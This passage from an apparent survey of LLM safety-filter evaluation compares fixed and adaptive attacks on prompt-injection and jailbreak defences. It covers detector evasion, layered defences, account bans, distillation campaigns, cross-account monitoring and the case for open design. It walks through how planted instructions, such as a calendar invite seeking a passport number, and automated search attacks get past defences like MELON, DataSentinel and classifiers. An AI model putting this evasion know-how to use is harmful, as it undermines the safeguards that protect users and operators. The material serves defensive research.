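Language models make such tests harder. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that an attacker on an image classifier could change each pixel by at most a small fixed amount, and a wrong label counted as success. An attacker on a chatbot can type anything, and someone has to judge whether the answer is harmful. Researchers often leave that judgement to another language model, which can distort the result. If a defence blocks answers using the same judge as the test, it will get a perfect score even when it lets through harmful answers that the judge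 fails to recognise.

### Why a fixed test set overstates protection

Suppose a filter blocks 99% of a collection of 10,000 known attacks. An attacker who finds one of the 100 that still work can use it repeatedly. The developer can train the filter on those 100 and reduce the measured attack success rate to zero, but that result is only weak evidence of how the filter handles attacks outside the collection.

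*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) reports attacks that evaded the paper's own detector without using any knowledge of it. They succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests to one small model and 47 of 50 to another, and the detector flagged none of them. The attack program tried only to overcome the models' refusals and never used the detector's score. Researchers often grade a detector by how well its scores rank unsafe inputs above safe ones in a fixed collection, but an attacker only has to find one unsafe input that scores below the threshold.

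### Google's comparison of fixed and adaptive attacks

Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a more direct comparison in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). In their main scenario, a user asks Gemini 2.0 to summarise a calendar invitation. The invitation contains planted instructions to copy the user's passport number from earlier in the conversation to a place where the attacker can read it. The researchers invented all the conversations and passport numbers.

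The researchers tested eight defences with three automated attack programs. For the fixed attacks, the programs developed their planted text against Gemini without a defence, and the researchers then tried the same text with each defence switched on. For the adaptive attacks, the programs developed their text with the defence already in place. The table gives the success rate of the best of the three programs on conversations that were not used to develop the text.

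| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | The prompt describes planted instructions and gives examples | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Special tokens mark the untrusted text | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Another model rewords the untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | A note after the untrusted text forbids revealing private data | 5.8% | 10.8% |
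| Perplexity filter | A program blocks text that a model finds improbable | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | The model reviews the untrusted text and its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | Another model compares the untrusted text with the response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User-instruction classifier | Another model compares the user's request with the response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

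The adaptive attack did better than the fixed attack against six of the eight defences. Across the 24 program-defence pairings, it did at least as well in 16 and worse in eight. However, the averages were almost equal, at 54.8% for fixed and 55.7% for adaptive. A real attacker could try both and keep the better one, which would raise the average to 65.5%.

Practising against a defence can make an attack worse. Against the retrieved-data classifier, the adaptive attack succeeded 14.8% of the time, while text developed without any knowledge of the classifier succeeded 68.2% of the time. Shi and colleagues suspect the same problem that Athalye's group found in image classifiers. A defence can make the feedback too noisy for the attack program to learn from, even though text that beats the defence exists. Someone who ran only the adaptive test would think the classifier was strong, so a sound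 evaluation needs both kinds of attack.

The user-instruction classifier did best and is one of the defences closest to output-level enforcement. It judges the response against the user's request and never reads the untrusted text, so the attacker can't address it directly. Shi and colleagues caution that the classifiers and the warning may suit this simple scenario, in which a single unexpected action reveals the attack.

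A later test shows that a fixed set of attacks can overstate a model's robustness. Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist planted instructions, then tested it on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. When the researchers ran their strongest attack program against Gemini 2.5 itself, it succeeded 53.6% of the time in an email scenario and 94.6% in a calendar scenario. The fixed set covered more tools and kinds of data than these two scenarios, so the percentages are not exactly comparable. Still, Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped at the fixed set.

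The adaptive programs in this study could practise on the defended model by trying a text, seeing the result and revising it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much a written description of the defence would have helped without that practice.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

In the broadest study of this kind, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025; published at USENIX Security 2026), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, they assumed that the attacker knows the design. They also set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to learn whether each defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take.

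They used four kinds of attacker:

- A gradient method adjusted the text using the model's internal calculations. They tried it on one defence.
- A language model learned from rewards as it attacked. They tried it on four defences, and gave it the method section of the paper describing each one.
- A search program had a language model revise its most promising attempts, for up to 800 queries. They tried it on eight defences.
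- More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes, mostly against the same eight defences. The organisers did not tell them which defences might be in place.

Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but against most, at least one attacker succeeded more than 90% of the time. Two defences that add instructions to the prompt had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks, but the search program beat both more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to ignore planted instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

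Four of the twelve defences were detectors, separate programs that flag suspicious text. The table gives results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard template, and the last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Detector | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
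| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but the search program beat it 71% of the time. When the search succeeded, the detectors had raised the median number of queries it needed from 13 to between 21 and 46, though an automated attacker can easily send 46 queries. Protect AI and PIGuard also stopped the agent from completing nearly half of the tasks it could do without them.

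The success rate also depended on the model. With GPT-5 Mini behind the same four detectors, the search succeeded between 49% and 81% of the time. With no detector, it succeeded against that model only 75% of the time.

The human results suggest that skill can make up for a lack of information. People and the search program attempted the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search program succeeded on 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%. The search program had feedback from the detectors' scores, whereas the competitors did not know whether a detector was present. However, the comparison pools the efforts of many people, and the search program ran only once on each combination.

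These results are less informative about filters on harmful answers:

- Ten of the twelve defences targeted prompt injection. The other two targeted jailbreaks, but one changed the prompt and the other changed the model's weights, so neither was a filter on answers.
- Three of the four detectors were small classifiers based on BERT, an older type of language model. PromptGuard has 86 million parameters, far fewer than the models that Anthropic trained as classifiers. Google has not published the design of the fourth, Model Armor.
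- The search program received each detector's confidence score as well as its verdict. Many services would not give an attacker that score.

The study therefore gives strong evidence that a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks does little to show that a defence is robust, but weaker evidence about a large classifier that checks answers for dangerous knowledge and reveals only whether it blocked them.

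### Defences that depend on a secret

For one of the twelve defences, Nasr and colleagues ran the attack both with and without knowledge of the design. MELON protects an agent that reads untrusted text, and it works in two runs:

1. The agent carries out the user's request as usual, and MELON records every tool it calls.
2. The agent runs again on the same untrusted text, but a hidden prompt replaces the user's request and asks only for a summary.
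3. If the second run makes any of the same tool calls as the first, MELON raises an alarm. The user's request can't have caused the call in the second run, so the untrusted text probably did.

An attacker therefore has to make the agent misbehave in the first run but not in the second. This should be harder for someone who doesn't know the second run exists.

| Attack on an agent running Llama 3.3 70B | No defence | MELON |
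|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 35% | 23% |
| Search, without knowledge of MELON | 100% | 76% |
| Search, with MELON's paper and code | not applicable | 95% |

The uninformed search found texts that happened to work in one run but not in the other. In this case, searching helped the attacker more than knowing the defence did. Switching from a fixed template to a search raised success by 53 percentage points, and knowing the defence added another 19.

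Knowing MELON's design still removed most of the protection that remained. MELON stopped 24% of attacks when the attacker didn't know its design and 5% when the attacker did, using a search that always succeeded without a defence. If both rates cover the study's full set of 80 test cases, successes rose from 61 to 76, which is more than chance would easily explain. But Nasr and colleagues say that results vary a lot between runs of the search, so the true effect of knowing the design could be noticeably larger or smaller than 19 percentage points. The informed attacker received both the paper and the code, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them helped.

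Data Sentinel, another of the twelve, relies on a different kind of secret, a random string that the attacker does not know even if they know the procedure. *DataSentinel* (2025) describes how the defender generates the string, for example of seven characters, and instructs a detection model to repeat it while ignoring the text under inspection. If the string is missing from the reply, the text has presumably overridden that instruction, and the defence flags the text.

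Nasr and colleagues used their learning attacker to make a model perform a different task from the one its user requested, such as sorting spam instead of judging whether a text is positive or negative. The defence failed in every case, and the model performed the attacker's tasks with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The attacker's early attempts all failed, but it then found a few partial successes and improved quickly, so a tester with a small budget might have stopped too soon and declared the defence sound.

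This attacker could tell when it was getting closer because its score depended partly on how likely the detection model was to repeat the secret string. An outsider would probably lack that information, but other work suggests that the weakness doesn't depend on it. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) reports that the general method behind Data Sentinel has a structural flaw that attackers can exploit without access to the detector's weights. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) reports a 100% failure rate for Data Sentinel under an adaptive attack.

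### Attacks that see only whether a filter blocked them

Most of these attackers received more feedback than a public service gives. But Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) report in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that an automated method beat classifiers guarding Anthropic's and OpenAI's models while learning only whether each query was blocked. Their accounts were exempt from bans. Hiding a classifier's scores therefore doesn't rule out an automated attack, though it may make one require more queries, as it did with image classifiers.

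Getting past a filter helps an attacker only if the answer is still good. Cunningham and colleagues measured how much two attacks on Claude Opus 4 reduced its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half.

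*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that some evasions leave a model's abilities nearly intact. Across 28 jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while the more capable Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%. By the same measure, the two attacks on Opus 4 had lowered its score by 56% and 34%. The two studies used different jailbreaks and partly different tests, so the figures do not form a single trend. But they show that an operator can't count on an attacker getting a poor answer, particularly from a strong model.

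### Which kinds of knowledge have experiments isolated?

An attacker may know the design of a defence, the text of its policy, or the exact model that does the checking. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) compared these kinds of knowledge at Uber. The guardrail is a language model that checks a user's request, and then the agent's response, against a written list of what the agent may do. Several AI models attacked it with three levels of knowledge. The first was the general architecture, the second was the exact model and the structure of its prompt, and the third was the full text of the list.

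The list helped the attackers most. With it, the strongest attacker still failed more than 85% of the time, and in all other conditions the guardrail caught at least 90% of attacks. Attackers who already knew that the guardrail existed gained no further advantage from knowing which model it used. These results make sense if attackers mainly need to know which requests will look acceptable. The evidence is thin, though, because Pal and colleagues give only summary figures, and the attacking models refused to write 17% to 71% of the first attacks.

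A list of forbidden wording can be even more useful to an attacker. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) tested a filter that looks for suspicious phrases in the notes an agent keeps about its work. The attacker plants a false note saying that a safety step is already complete. When a language model was given the list of phrases and wrote notes that avoided them, the attack succeeded as often as it did without the filter. The notes were ordinary sentences that a real agent might write, so blocking them would also have blocked genuine notes. The paper's own defence checks each note against a record of what the agent did, regardless of wording. No attack got past it, and the upper confidence limit on the adaptive attack's success rate was 1.3%.

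Attackers who know exactly how a defence works can still fail. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a defence developed at Microsoft that adjusts a model's internal values while the model reads untrusted text. It isn't an output filter, but the tests gave attackers unusually full access. Attackers who had the exact adjustment and used gradients against it succeeded in at most 2 of 52 trials. A search that only tried different wordings and watched the results broke 3 of 18 samples. The two tests used different cases, so they don't show that knowing less helps an attacker. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text unreliable, so the gradient method may have been too weak to make use of what the attackers knew.

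Some papers distinguish between levels of attacker knowledge without testing them all. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), a paper on a defence that checks prompts, defines one attacker who is unaware of the defence, another who knows that it exists and a third who knows its exact rule. Its experiments cover only the unaware attacker, and it claims no robustness against the one who knows the rule.

| What the attacker has | Best evidence | Did the experiment isolate it? |
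|---|---|---|
| Awareness that a defence exists | People beat all 29 combinations without being told | No, because no informed group tried the same tasks |
| The written design and code | Success against MELON rose from 76% to 95% | Yes, for one defence, with paper and code together |
| The text of the policy | The list was the most useful information about Uber's guardrail | Partly, with summary figures only |
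| The identity of the checking model | It gave no further advantage at Uber | Partly, with summary figures only |
| Practice on the defended system | Google's adaptive attacks did better against six of eight defences | Largely, though the effect varied with the attack program |
| Pass or block decisions | They were enough for one automated attack in 2026 | No, because there was no matched attack without them |
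| The filter's scores | Nasr and colleagues gave them to the search program | No, because there was no matched search without them |
| Full internal access | Attackers succeeded in at most 2 of 52 trials against CounterSteer | No, because the attack without access used other cases |

The test of Progent, the system that checks an agent's tool calls, provides a second comparison between attackers who know the design and those who don't. The informed attacker had no overall advantage. Another experiment, with ten attempts, separates the benefit of retrying from the benefit of reading the replies.

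None of the comparisons that isolate the effect of knowing the defence used a classifier trained to recognise dangerous information in answers. Anthropic described its system's architecture to participants in its 2025 bounty programme, but the programme had no uninformed group attacking the same system, so the results can't show how much the description helped.

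## Do more layers help against an attacker who knows them?

Large services rarely depend on a single filter. Anthropic, for example, trains its models to refuse, runs a probe and a classifier on exchanges, and bans accounts that misuse the service. Security engineers call this defence in depth: if one safeguard fails, another can still stop the attack. The benefit depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same attacks, and on what an attacker learns from each refusal.

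### How misses combine

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, the second filter catches 90% of what the first lets through, and together they miss 1%. If the second misses 73% of what the first misses, together they miss 7.3%, which is little better than one filter alone. In general

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

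An operator can estimate the last factor by running both filters on old attacks. The estimate may not hold for new attacks, because someone who knows both filters can look for prompts that beat both. Two filters of different kinds, such as Anthropic's probe and classifier, will probably work better than two of the same kind.

### What a visible refusal gives away

Suppose each of two layers passes one attempt in 100. If the attacker sees only whether an answer came through, the attack takes about 100 × 100 = 10,000 attempts on average. If the attacker can see which layer blocked each attempt, they can solve the layers one at a time, which takes about 100 attempts for each layer, or 200 in total. With three layers, the attack takes about a million attempts in the first case and 300 in the second.

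This arithmetic rests on several assumptions:

- Every attempt has the same 1% chance at each layer, whatever happened before.
- The layers' decisions are independent of each other.
- The attacker can keep what beat the first layer while changing what the second layer checks.
- Nobody limits the number of attempts.

The third assumption is the most doubtful. If a change that gets past the second layer makes the first one block again, the total rises back towards 10,000. This is more likely when both layers score the same text.

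Services often reveal which layer acted, because a classifier's stop signal looks different from the model's own refusal. An answer that begins and then breaks off shows that the prompt passed any earlier check. Knowing the design helps an attacker interpret these signs.

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can beat a layered pipeline one component at a time. The detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested added only a few dozen queries at most to the attacker's work.

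### Ten attempts against a layered defence

In November 2026, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, compared single defences with a layered one on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The layered defence has three parts:

1. Markers around the user's message, with an instruction to treat everything inside them as data.
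2. A reminder of the model's safety obligations, placed after the message.
3. An output check, in which the same model rereads its answer in a new context without the prompt. If it judges the answer harmful, the program substitutes a refusal.

Both tests used 300 forbidden tasks from HarmBench, a public test collection. In the fixed test, each model received one ready-made prompt per task. In the adaptive test, another small model wrote the prompts and had up to ten attempts per task, reading each reply before trying again. A separate classifier judged every answer. The last two columns of the table show refusals of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

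| Defence | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed | Llama, ten attempts | Qwen, false refusals | Llama, false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| Reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% | 10.8% | 22.8% |
| Markers | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% | 12.4% | 13.6% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% | 19.6% | 25.6% |

Attacks succeeded least often against the layered defence in every test, although on Llama its advantage over the reminder alone under adaptive attack could be due to chance. Allowing ten attempts still raised the attack success rate against it from 9.7% to 45.0% on Qwen and from 4.0% to 11.7% on Llama. On Llama, the reminder and the markers looked equally good against fixed prompts, but the markers failed about twice as often against ten attempts.

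Adding the output check helped more than adding a second input defence. Bayoumi and colleagues kept the answers the check suppressed, so they could calculate what would have happened without it. On Qwen's fixed test, adding the reminder to the markers lowered attack success from 20.3% to 18.3%, and adding the output check lowered it to 9.7%. They explain that both input defences need the model to obey an added instruction while it reads the attacker's text, whereas the output check runs where that text is absent. On Llama, the reminder stopped three more tasks and the check another six, which are too few to conclude much from.

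This comparison uses only fixed prompts. Nobody tested the two input defences together without the output check under adaptive attack, so the output check's separate contribution is unknown. Compared with markers alone, the two additions together cut Qwen's attack success by about half on fixed prompts, but by only about a fifth when the attacker had ten attempts.

The 73% in the opening example comes from the same study. Of the tasks the attacker completed on Qwen against the markers, it also completed 73% against the reminder. Bayoumi and colleagues infer from this that input defences share a weakness. But the attacker beat the reminder on 60.3% of all tasks, so an overlap of about 60% would have occurred even if the failures were unrelated. The attacker also wrote different prompts in the two runs, so the figure doesn't show how often a single prompt would beat both defences.

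Extra layers raised false refusals by 10 percentage points on Qwen and nearly 18 on Llama. Most of the increase came from the input defences. The output check accounted for only 16 of 49 false refusals on Qwen and 4 of 64 on Llama, so an operator might get a better trade-off by keeping the check and reducing input hardening. Ordinary users would see far fewer false refusals, since the test prompts were chosen to provoke them.

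An earlier version of the defence shows how a badly placed layer can let attacks bypass the others. A classifier checked each prompt first, and only prompts it flagged received the input defences. It cleared 116 of the 300 harmful tasks, and these accounted for nearly three quarters of the successful attacks. Bayoumi and colleagues removed the classifier and applied the input defences to every prompt. Anthropic's cascade runs the same risk if its first check misses an attack.

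### Were the replies what helped the attacker?

Bayoumi and colleagues tested on Qwen whether hiding the replies protects the model, as it should if attackers gain mainly by reading refusals. On a sample of 100 tasks, they told the attacker only that each attempt had failed.

| Tasks completed out of 100 | No defence | Layered defence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 33 | 11 |
| Ten attempts, replies hidden | 70 | 41 |
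| Ten attempts, replies visible | 72 | 48 |

Against the layered defence, the attacker achieved 30 of the 37 additional successes without reading anything. The remaining seven could easily be due to chance. Making refusals less informative would therefore have done little against this attacker.

The result is weaker evidence against the 200-attempt calculation. A blocked answer came back as a refusal, so the attacker could not easily tell whether the refusal came from the model or the output check. Ten attempts also give an attacker little chance to defeat the layers one at a time, and a small attacking model may be poor at learning from what it reads. Bayoumi and colleagues did not tell the attacker which defence it faced, so the study measures how much retrying helps rather than how much knowing the design helps.

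The experiment casts doubt on the assumption that every attempt is equally likely to succeed. If each attempt on the full set of tasks had an independent 9.7% chance against Qwen's layered defence, at least one of ten would succeed 64% of the time. The measured rate was 45.0%. On Llama, the same calculation gives 34%, against a measured 11.7%. The attacker evidently succeeds quickly on some tasks and fails many times on others.

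### What layers cost ordinary users

In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) tested layered defences against people who had some idea of how they worked. The study used an online game, run by the security company Lakera, in which players try to get a password out of a language model. Each level has a different defence, and the level's description hints at how that defence works. Over five weeks in autumn 2024, 15,448 players sent about 280,000 prompts.

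Three levels each used one defence: a search for telltale strings, a second model that judged the exchange, or a long set of instructions to the guarded model. The final level combined all three. Everyone who reached it had beaten each defence separately, yet only 2.9% to 6.4% of them beat the combination, depending on the job the model was doing. This is encouraging, but players could give up whenever they lost interest, and an attacker with more at stake would probably persist for longer.

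The defences also caught different attacks. When Pfister and colleagues sent the last prompt of each session to all three defences, only 14.5% of the attacks triggered all of them. But players had written those prompts for particular levels, so attacks designed against the combined defences might expose more shared weaknesses.

To measure how much a defense disrupts ordinary users, Pfister and colleagues use the session completion rate, the share of those users' sessions in which the system blocks nothing. This rate can fall quickly as sessions get longer. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless prompts, about 90% of ten-prompt sessions finish without a block. With two such filters, either of which can block a prompt, about 82% do.

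An operator with several filters can also choose how many must agree before the system blocks. The next table assumes three independent filters that each miss 10% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of harmless prompts.

| The system blocks when | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any filter flags | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| At least two flag | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three flag | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

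Pfister and colleagues choose the rule that maximises

V = (1 − λ)·Q + λ·R

where Q is the share of attackers who fail, R is the session completion rate, and λ is the weight that the operator gives to ordinary users. In their data, the best rule depended on λ and could lie between blocking on any flag and requiring all three.

The completion rate does not measure all of the damage. Strong security instructions made the model's answers shorter and changed their content even when it refused nothing. A separate output filter avoids this problem because it leaves permitted answers alone. Completion rates also differed greatly between 1,000 general prompts and 60 harmless prompts that Pfister and colleagues wrote to resemble attacks, so an operator needs to test with sample prompts from its own users.

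### Making attempts expensive

All the layers so far check text, which an attacker can keep rewriting. Other layers limit how often the attacker can try. These limits most clearly help when a defence keeps no record of earlier attempts. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested models that treated every attempt as a new conversation. Attack success was at most 1% on the first attempt and between 8.3% and 19.0% after 15 rounds. For comparison, 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would produce at least one success about 14% of the time.

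Pfister and colleagues calculated that ending a session after three flags would have stopped 75% of the attacks that none of the game's three filters caught. Most of the players behind these attacks had set off a filter several times before they found a prompt that worked. The calculation assumes that they could not open a new session. A low limit also ends the sessions of some honest users.

Outside a game, the equivalent is to ban the account. Suppose a service bans an account after 20 blocked attempts and the attacker needs four hours to obtain another. An attack that takes 10,000 attempts then uses up 500 accounts and 2,000 hours, while one that takes 200 uses up 10 accounts and 40 hours. Knowing about the ban doesn't shorten the four hours, but knowing the filter can still help if it lets the attacker practise on a private copy, where attempts don't count towards a ban.

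The price of queries alone is a weak obstacle. Davies and colleagues spent about $330 on the 660,000 queries in their attack on Anthropic's classifier. The attack set off many flags, and they expect that Anthropic would have banned ordinary accounts. At a limit of 1,000 queries a day, one account would need nearly two years to send that many, but 1,000 accounts could do it in a day. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) treats an attacker's query budget as depending on funds, the provider's limits and the attacker's ability to get around those limits.

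*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) scores services by the estimated dollar cost of finding a reusable jailbreak. It calculates this cost from the price of a query, the share of candidate jailbreaks that work, and the number of samples needed to confirm one. The estimate assumes that an attacker tests each candidate on eight samples and pays for the full test only if at least half succeed, which is more realistic than assuming a full test every time.

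### Attackers with thousands of accounts

Bans have been least effective against organisations. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI companies to copy Claude's abilities by training their own models on its answers. According to Anthropic, the companies collected over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They used resellers that replaced each account as Anthropic banned it, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

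Rate limits also fail when attackers spread their requests across many accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites a later Anthropic report of a reseller that forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts. That is about six requests per account per day, fewer than many honest users send. These attackers wanted large amounts of ordinary output, whereas someone seeking a few dangerous answers may need far fewer accounts.

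Bans are still routine against smaller operations. In June 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity over the previous year, a subset of all its bans. These bans are evidence that the company acts on what it finds, but the figure doesn't measure how many of those people returned under another name.

### Identity checks and the attacker's time

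A ban sets an attacker back more when a new account is hard to get. After the copying campaigns, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had used most. Organisations also need approval to use Claude Mythos. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* recommends stronger identity or payment checks because a defence that tracks users over time needs stable identities.

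*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to include these measures in a risk estimate. Hired attackers test the filters without losing their accounts. They learn when the service would have banned them, and each such ban adds hours to their recorded time. Another team works out how many hours a ban should add by trying to get past the identity checks. Experts then adjust that number for methods the team can't legally try.

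The next step is to ask how the delay changes an attacker's prospects. Let p₀(t) be the chance that a person causes serious harm after t days of work with an unguarded model, and p₁(t) the chance with a guarded one. If the person needs r answers, would normally obtain Q a day and spends E(r) extra days evading the safeguards, then

p₁(r/Q + E(r)) = p₀(r/Q)

Suppose an attacker needs 200 answers and can get ten a day, but evading the safeguards takes another 40 days. The attacker then needs 60 days instead of the 20 needed with an unguarded model. If half of all attackers would work for 20 days but only a tenth would work for 60, the share who get all 200 answers falls from 50% to 10%.

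This approach doesn't require any layer to be unbreakable, and the testers may know the whole design. But its figures depend on guesses about how long attackers would persist, and Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model. They also limit it to novices with less than $30,000, so it doesn't cover a company or government with thousands of accounts.

### Looking across accounts

A provider can look for attempts that belong together even when they come from different accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that works in four steps:

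1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. A program converts the request into numbers that represent its meaning.
3. It places the request in a group with similar ones from all users.
4. When a group has gathered enough suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and decides whether they form an attack.

Brown and colleagues hid test attacks in simulated traffic. Each attack divided a cybersecurity task among accounts, so that each request looked like ordinary engineering. The researchers' monitor caught the attacks about 30% earlier than one that judged each conversation separately, and it added almost no delay to about 99% of requests. The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, so it may be smaller on a large service, which has far more harmless traffic than the simulation did.

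Testers with full access to the monitor attacked it for two months, and Brown and colleagues used the results to improve it. They found that it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused similar prompts across accounts. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026), such a monitor cut the success rate of two automated attacks from about 80% to below 10%, but attackers who adapted to its published design succeeded up to 100% of the time.

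Khilar explains that some campaigns are hard to detect because honest users also act in groups, for example when a class does the same homework or a company runs a script from several accounts. If an honest group that looks exactly like the attackers appears in a share π of weeks, a monitor that raises false alarms in a share α of weeks can detect the attack at most α/π of the time. With α at 1% and π at 20%, that limit is 5%.

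In tests on real chat logs, Khilar's monitors caught campaigns that used standard training questions in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. Monitors that checked each account separately caught almost none. Some campaigns escaped every monitor, but a small model trained on their answers gained at most 42% as much as one trained on answers from a detectable campaign. This evidence comes from one small model and one mathematics test. Khilar also found no usable monitor when attackers made up 2.5% or less of the accounts, and on a large service their share could be much lower.

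A later review of logs can use evidence that never appears in the text. Anthropic says it traced the copying campaigns through network addresses, shared payment methods and the timing of requests, none of which change when an attacker rewords a prompt. It says it found one campaign while it was still running. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company disrupted operations in seven areas of harm between December 2025 and August 2026 and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, though a list of detected operations can't show how many went unnoticed. Review comes too late for answers the attacker already has, so it is more useful against an operation that needs the model for weeks.

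### Retraining after a new attack

A jailbreak is less useful if it stops working soon after the provider notices it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how much a prompt classifier could learn from one successful example of each of six kinds of attack. They had a language model write 1,000 variations on each kind and retrained the classifier on them. The success rate fell more than 240-fold for new attacks of the same kinds and more than 15-fold for altered versions, while refusals of harmless prompts rose slightly.

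The smaller figure better reflects the effect on an attacker who knows about the retraining and adapts the attack. If attempts were independent, a 15-fold cut would mean the attacker needs 15 times as many attempts on average to succeed, and each attempt might lead to a ban. Anthropic's classifier against the jailbreak that led to export controls on Fable 5 is a recent example of such a repair.

A detector that is retrained often can stay accurate without correct labels. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that a detector retrained every week on its own verdicts stayed as accurate as one retrained on correct labels. With monthly retraining, its detection rate fell to 95.6% at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, while the detector with correct labels kept its original performance. *JailbreaksOverTime* attributes the weekly result to the slow pace at which universal jailbreaks changed. If attackers suddenly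 changed methods, a detector could misclassify the new attacks and then be retrained on those errors.

All of this depends on the provider finding the attack, and an attacker can delay that by using a jailbreak rarely and telling nobody. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying for reported jailbreaks, buying them on black markets and updating the classifiers every 24 hours. They allow a month to bring risk back down after a serious failure. In their simulation, which uses example figures, risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, because the harm required long preparation. They have no comparable argument for harm that takes only days, since the damage could be done before the provider responded.

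## Does keeping the mechanism secret make it safer?

An operator can also try to keep attackers from learning how its filter works. Few experiments have measured how much this helps, so the debate relies mostly on older arguments about military codes and commercial software. These arguments give an operator good reasons to hide some parts of a filter, but not to depend on its design staying secret.

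### Kerckhoffs, Shannon and open design

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La cryptographie militaire*, an article on how armies should encrypt their messages. He set six requirements for a military system. One, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy, so that no harm results if the enemy captures it. Another is that officers must be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they want.

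Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean hiding the physical parts of a system, such as codebooks, tables and machines, and not the key. He opposed relying on such secrecy because an army has to give these parts to many people, and the enemy could capture them in any battle. He urged the war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

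Some experts in Kerckhoffs's time thought a code had to stay unbroken for only three or four hours, because wartime orders quickly lose their value. Kerckhoffs objected that once the enemy has broken one message, it can immediately read every other message in the same key. A universal jailbreak causes a similar problem. Finding one may take weeks, but using it for each further question then takes little effort.

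Claude Shannon built the principle into a mathematical theory of codes in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), which assumes that the enemy knows the system and lacks only the key. He calls this assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, but also realistic in the long run, because designers must expect the enemy to find out their system.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of MIT applied the idea to computers in a 1975 paper, parts of which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in the lecture slides *Principles*. Under their rule of "open design", protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, and not on the attacker's ignorance. Reviewers can then examine the design without weakening it, and sceptical users can check it for themselves. They add that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret, though this applies less to a filter that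 runs only on the operator's own machines.

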